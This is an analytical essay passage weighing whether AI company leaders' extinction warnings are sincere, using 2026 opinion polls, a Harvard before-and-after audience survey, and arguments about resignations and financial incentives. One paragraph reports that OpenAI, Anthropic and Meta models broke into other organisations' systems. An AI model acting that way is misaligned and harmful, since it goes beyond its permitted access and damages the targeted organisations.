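Serazio's argument is about the effect of the warnings and allows that the risks may be real, so proof that the leaders are sincere would not refute it. But the argument needs evidence that the warnings attract customers or investors. Investment grew after the 2023 letter, but investors had other reasons to put money into AI, including its rapid improvement. Serazio also studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. In paid advertising, then, the companies seem to promise help with work and not mention extinction. They may think that danger appeals more to investors than to customers.

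President Trump made a cruder charge on 14 September, when he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The word implies that the danger is not real and that somebody knows it isn't. Trump also had a stake in the question. He opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

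### What Americans told the pollsters

The polling company Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. When asked whether advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% said it was "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63% (*Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

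The 17% figure is hard to interpret because Landymore describes these people as almost certain that AI "could" wipe everyone out, which may mean only that they think extinction is possible.

The pollsters also asked about AI leaders who warn that the technology could ultimately kill humanity. About half the respondents thought the leaders genuinely believed this, while 26% said the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Roughly a quarter gave neither answer. Someone who thinks the leaders are truly afraid but inflate the odds could reasonably have chosen either of the first two answers, so the 26% does not measure how many people suspected strategic exaggeration.

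Trump's voters did not all share his view. In the *Politico* poll, 60% of them saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters. But the interviews took place around the day of the "hoax" remark, so many respondents may not have heard it. The two parties were further apart on a broader question in a poll the following week. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

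Later in September, Quinnipiac University's national poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% had none at all and 29% had "not so much"), and only 3% had a lot.

### Worried by people they don't trust

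At least 47% of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned about human survival and also had little or no trust in AI company leaders, since the two groups, at 73% and 74%, add up to 147%.

People can distrust AI leaders without thinking they are lying. If the *Politico* and Quinnipiac samples both represent the American public, at least about a quarter of Americans distrust the leaders but think they believe their own warnings. These people may doubt the leaders' competence or goodwill, or find it hard to trust someone who says a technology could kill everyone and keeps building it.

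Distrust can add to the worry, because someone who thinks the people in charge of AI are careless or greedy has one more reason to fear it. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. People who distrust AI companies would also want someone else to check their work, and 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

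People who see an AI leader's warning as an admission, like the convicted criminal's call for stronger courts in the 1966 experiment, will probably take it more seriously than people who see it as a boast. Pollsters did not ask respondents which way they saw it.

Landymore concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". The polls do show that most people agree with the leaders that there is a danger, but many could have reached that view independently.

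### Why the polls cannot show what the warnings did

Americans were uneasy about AI well before September. The table compares polls from before and after the warnings. The first figure is from YouGov (2026), and the second is from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), which reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Respondents' view | Share |
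|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 9–11 May | AI is developing too fast | 71% |
| Jain | 29 May to 3 June | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% |
| The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Ortutay and Sanders | Published 8 October | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

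The share who thought AI was developing too fast was lower after the warnings than before, though different pollsters asked the question. The figures on extinction, 27% in the earlier poll and 73% in the later one, can't be compared, because someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can still be concerned about it. The answers offered also affect the results. In the *Politico* poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue it. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose slowing down, while only 30% chose stopping until the systems' safety could be evaluated.

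Asking the same question in successive polls helps show whether the warnings changed public opinion, but it can miss some changes. Quinnipiac found that 53% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since its March poll. The warnings therefore don't seem to have changed people's general view of AI much, but they may have changed how people thought about extinction. Even if *Politico* had also asked its questions a month earlier, the margin of error on the difference between the two polls would have been about 3.1 points, so the comparison could have missed a small effect.

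A larger change could have had other causes. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and Meta reported a similar case in August. ABC7 notes that people had disabled some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. These incidents could have alarmed people regardless of what AI leaders said. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

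Longer trends also make it hard to isolate the effect of the warnings. YouGov (2025) had already found growing concern about AI ending the human race, and Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed (45% to 44%). To measure the warnings' effect, a researcher would have had to show them to a random half of a sample and compare the two halves.

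Concern expressed in a poll may also not mean much. In Jain's survey, only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it in their top two. They were nearly all of the voters who thought extinction likely.

### An audience asked before and after

A survey at Harvard in March 2026 came closer to measuring the effect of a warning, because the same people answered it before and after an evening event. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares,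 covers the 89 of about 180 attendees who answered both times.

Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% one. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The question also told people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, so 70% was not an estimate of the overall risk.

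People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The less informed people may have learned more from the arguments, or they may have been less able to spot weak ones.

The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of them dropped out of the comparison. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more worry after the talk, although their answers were anonymous. There was also no control group that heard a different talk or none. But little else could have changed people's minds in an hour, so the talk probably caused at least some of the rise in reported worry. It could have done so whether or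 not Soares exaggerated, so the survey can't show whether he did.

### Alexander's three tests of sincerity

Alexander offers three arguments against the theory that the warnings are a corporate plot. The most general is that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half of the 1,580 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio began warning the public in 2023, the year Hinton left Google. LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, is not worried.

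This rules out the idea that companies invented the fear to sell their products. It is a much weaker check on the figures that company leaders give, because independent experts disagree widely. Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10% to 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, puts the chance that it will kill everyone at about 80%. A leader who privately believed 10% could announce 50% and still find a respected outsider who agreed. Alexander also doesn't compare company researchers' estimates with those of academics, which would better test whether working for a company raises people's estimates.

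Alexander next argues that the leaders were worried before they had companies to promote. Amodei took part in a recorded debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not see how this would help the company beat its competitors.

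This is good evidence against regulatory capture as the origin of Amodei's views. He was calling for cooperation nine years before the 2026 essay, and by Hedley's account a business-minded colleague saw no commercial advantage in it. But someone who has worried about a danger since 2013 can still overstate it in 2026, and none of the early remarks that Alexander quotes includes a probability to compare with what Amodei says now.

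The polls give some support to the remaining argument, that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that wanted to make its product attractive would not be pleased that 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development. Talk of extinction also does not seem to have distracted people from other harms. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

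Exaggerating risks to achieve regulatory capture would not be so foolish, because a company seeking rules that keep out smaller rivals would want the public to demand regulation. It would still be a gamble, since 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent standards, which large companies would also have to meet. Companies also sometimes do foolish things, so the foolishness of a plan is weak evidence that nobody tried it.

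### Resignations that cost money

Some of the people giving warnings have risked or given up large sums of money. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, and that Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Their willingness to lose that much is evidence of sincerity, because a researcher who thought the danger was imaginary would have had little reason to do so. Someone who has given up shares also no longer profits from raising their price.

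A resignation is better evidence that a speaker believes the risk is serious than of how large they believe it is. People who believe there is a 10% chance of everyone dying might well resign, and so might people who believe the chance is 80%. Suppose the second group is twice as likely to do so. If a speaker claims 80% and a listener thinks they are equally likely to believe either figure, the listener should consider 80% twice as likely as 10% after the speaker resigns. That still leaves a one-in-three chance that the speaker believes 10%.

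Someone who leaves an AI company to warn the public no longer has a reason to promote its products, but does have a reason to frighten people into action. People who resign are also likely to be the most worried, so their risk estimates will tend to be higher than those of colleagues who stayed.

Their sacrifices are not evidence that Amodei or Altman is sincere, since both have kept their jobs. Coxon accuses Anthropic's leaders of softening their private fears for the press, which in a way supports their sincerity. He had given up his stake in the company when he wrote this and was criticising its leaders, so he had little reason to make them seem more sincere. If he is right, their public statements understate what they believe. But this is one person's account of private conversations, and he wants the public to be more alarmed.
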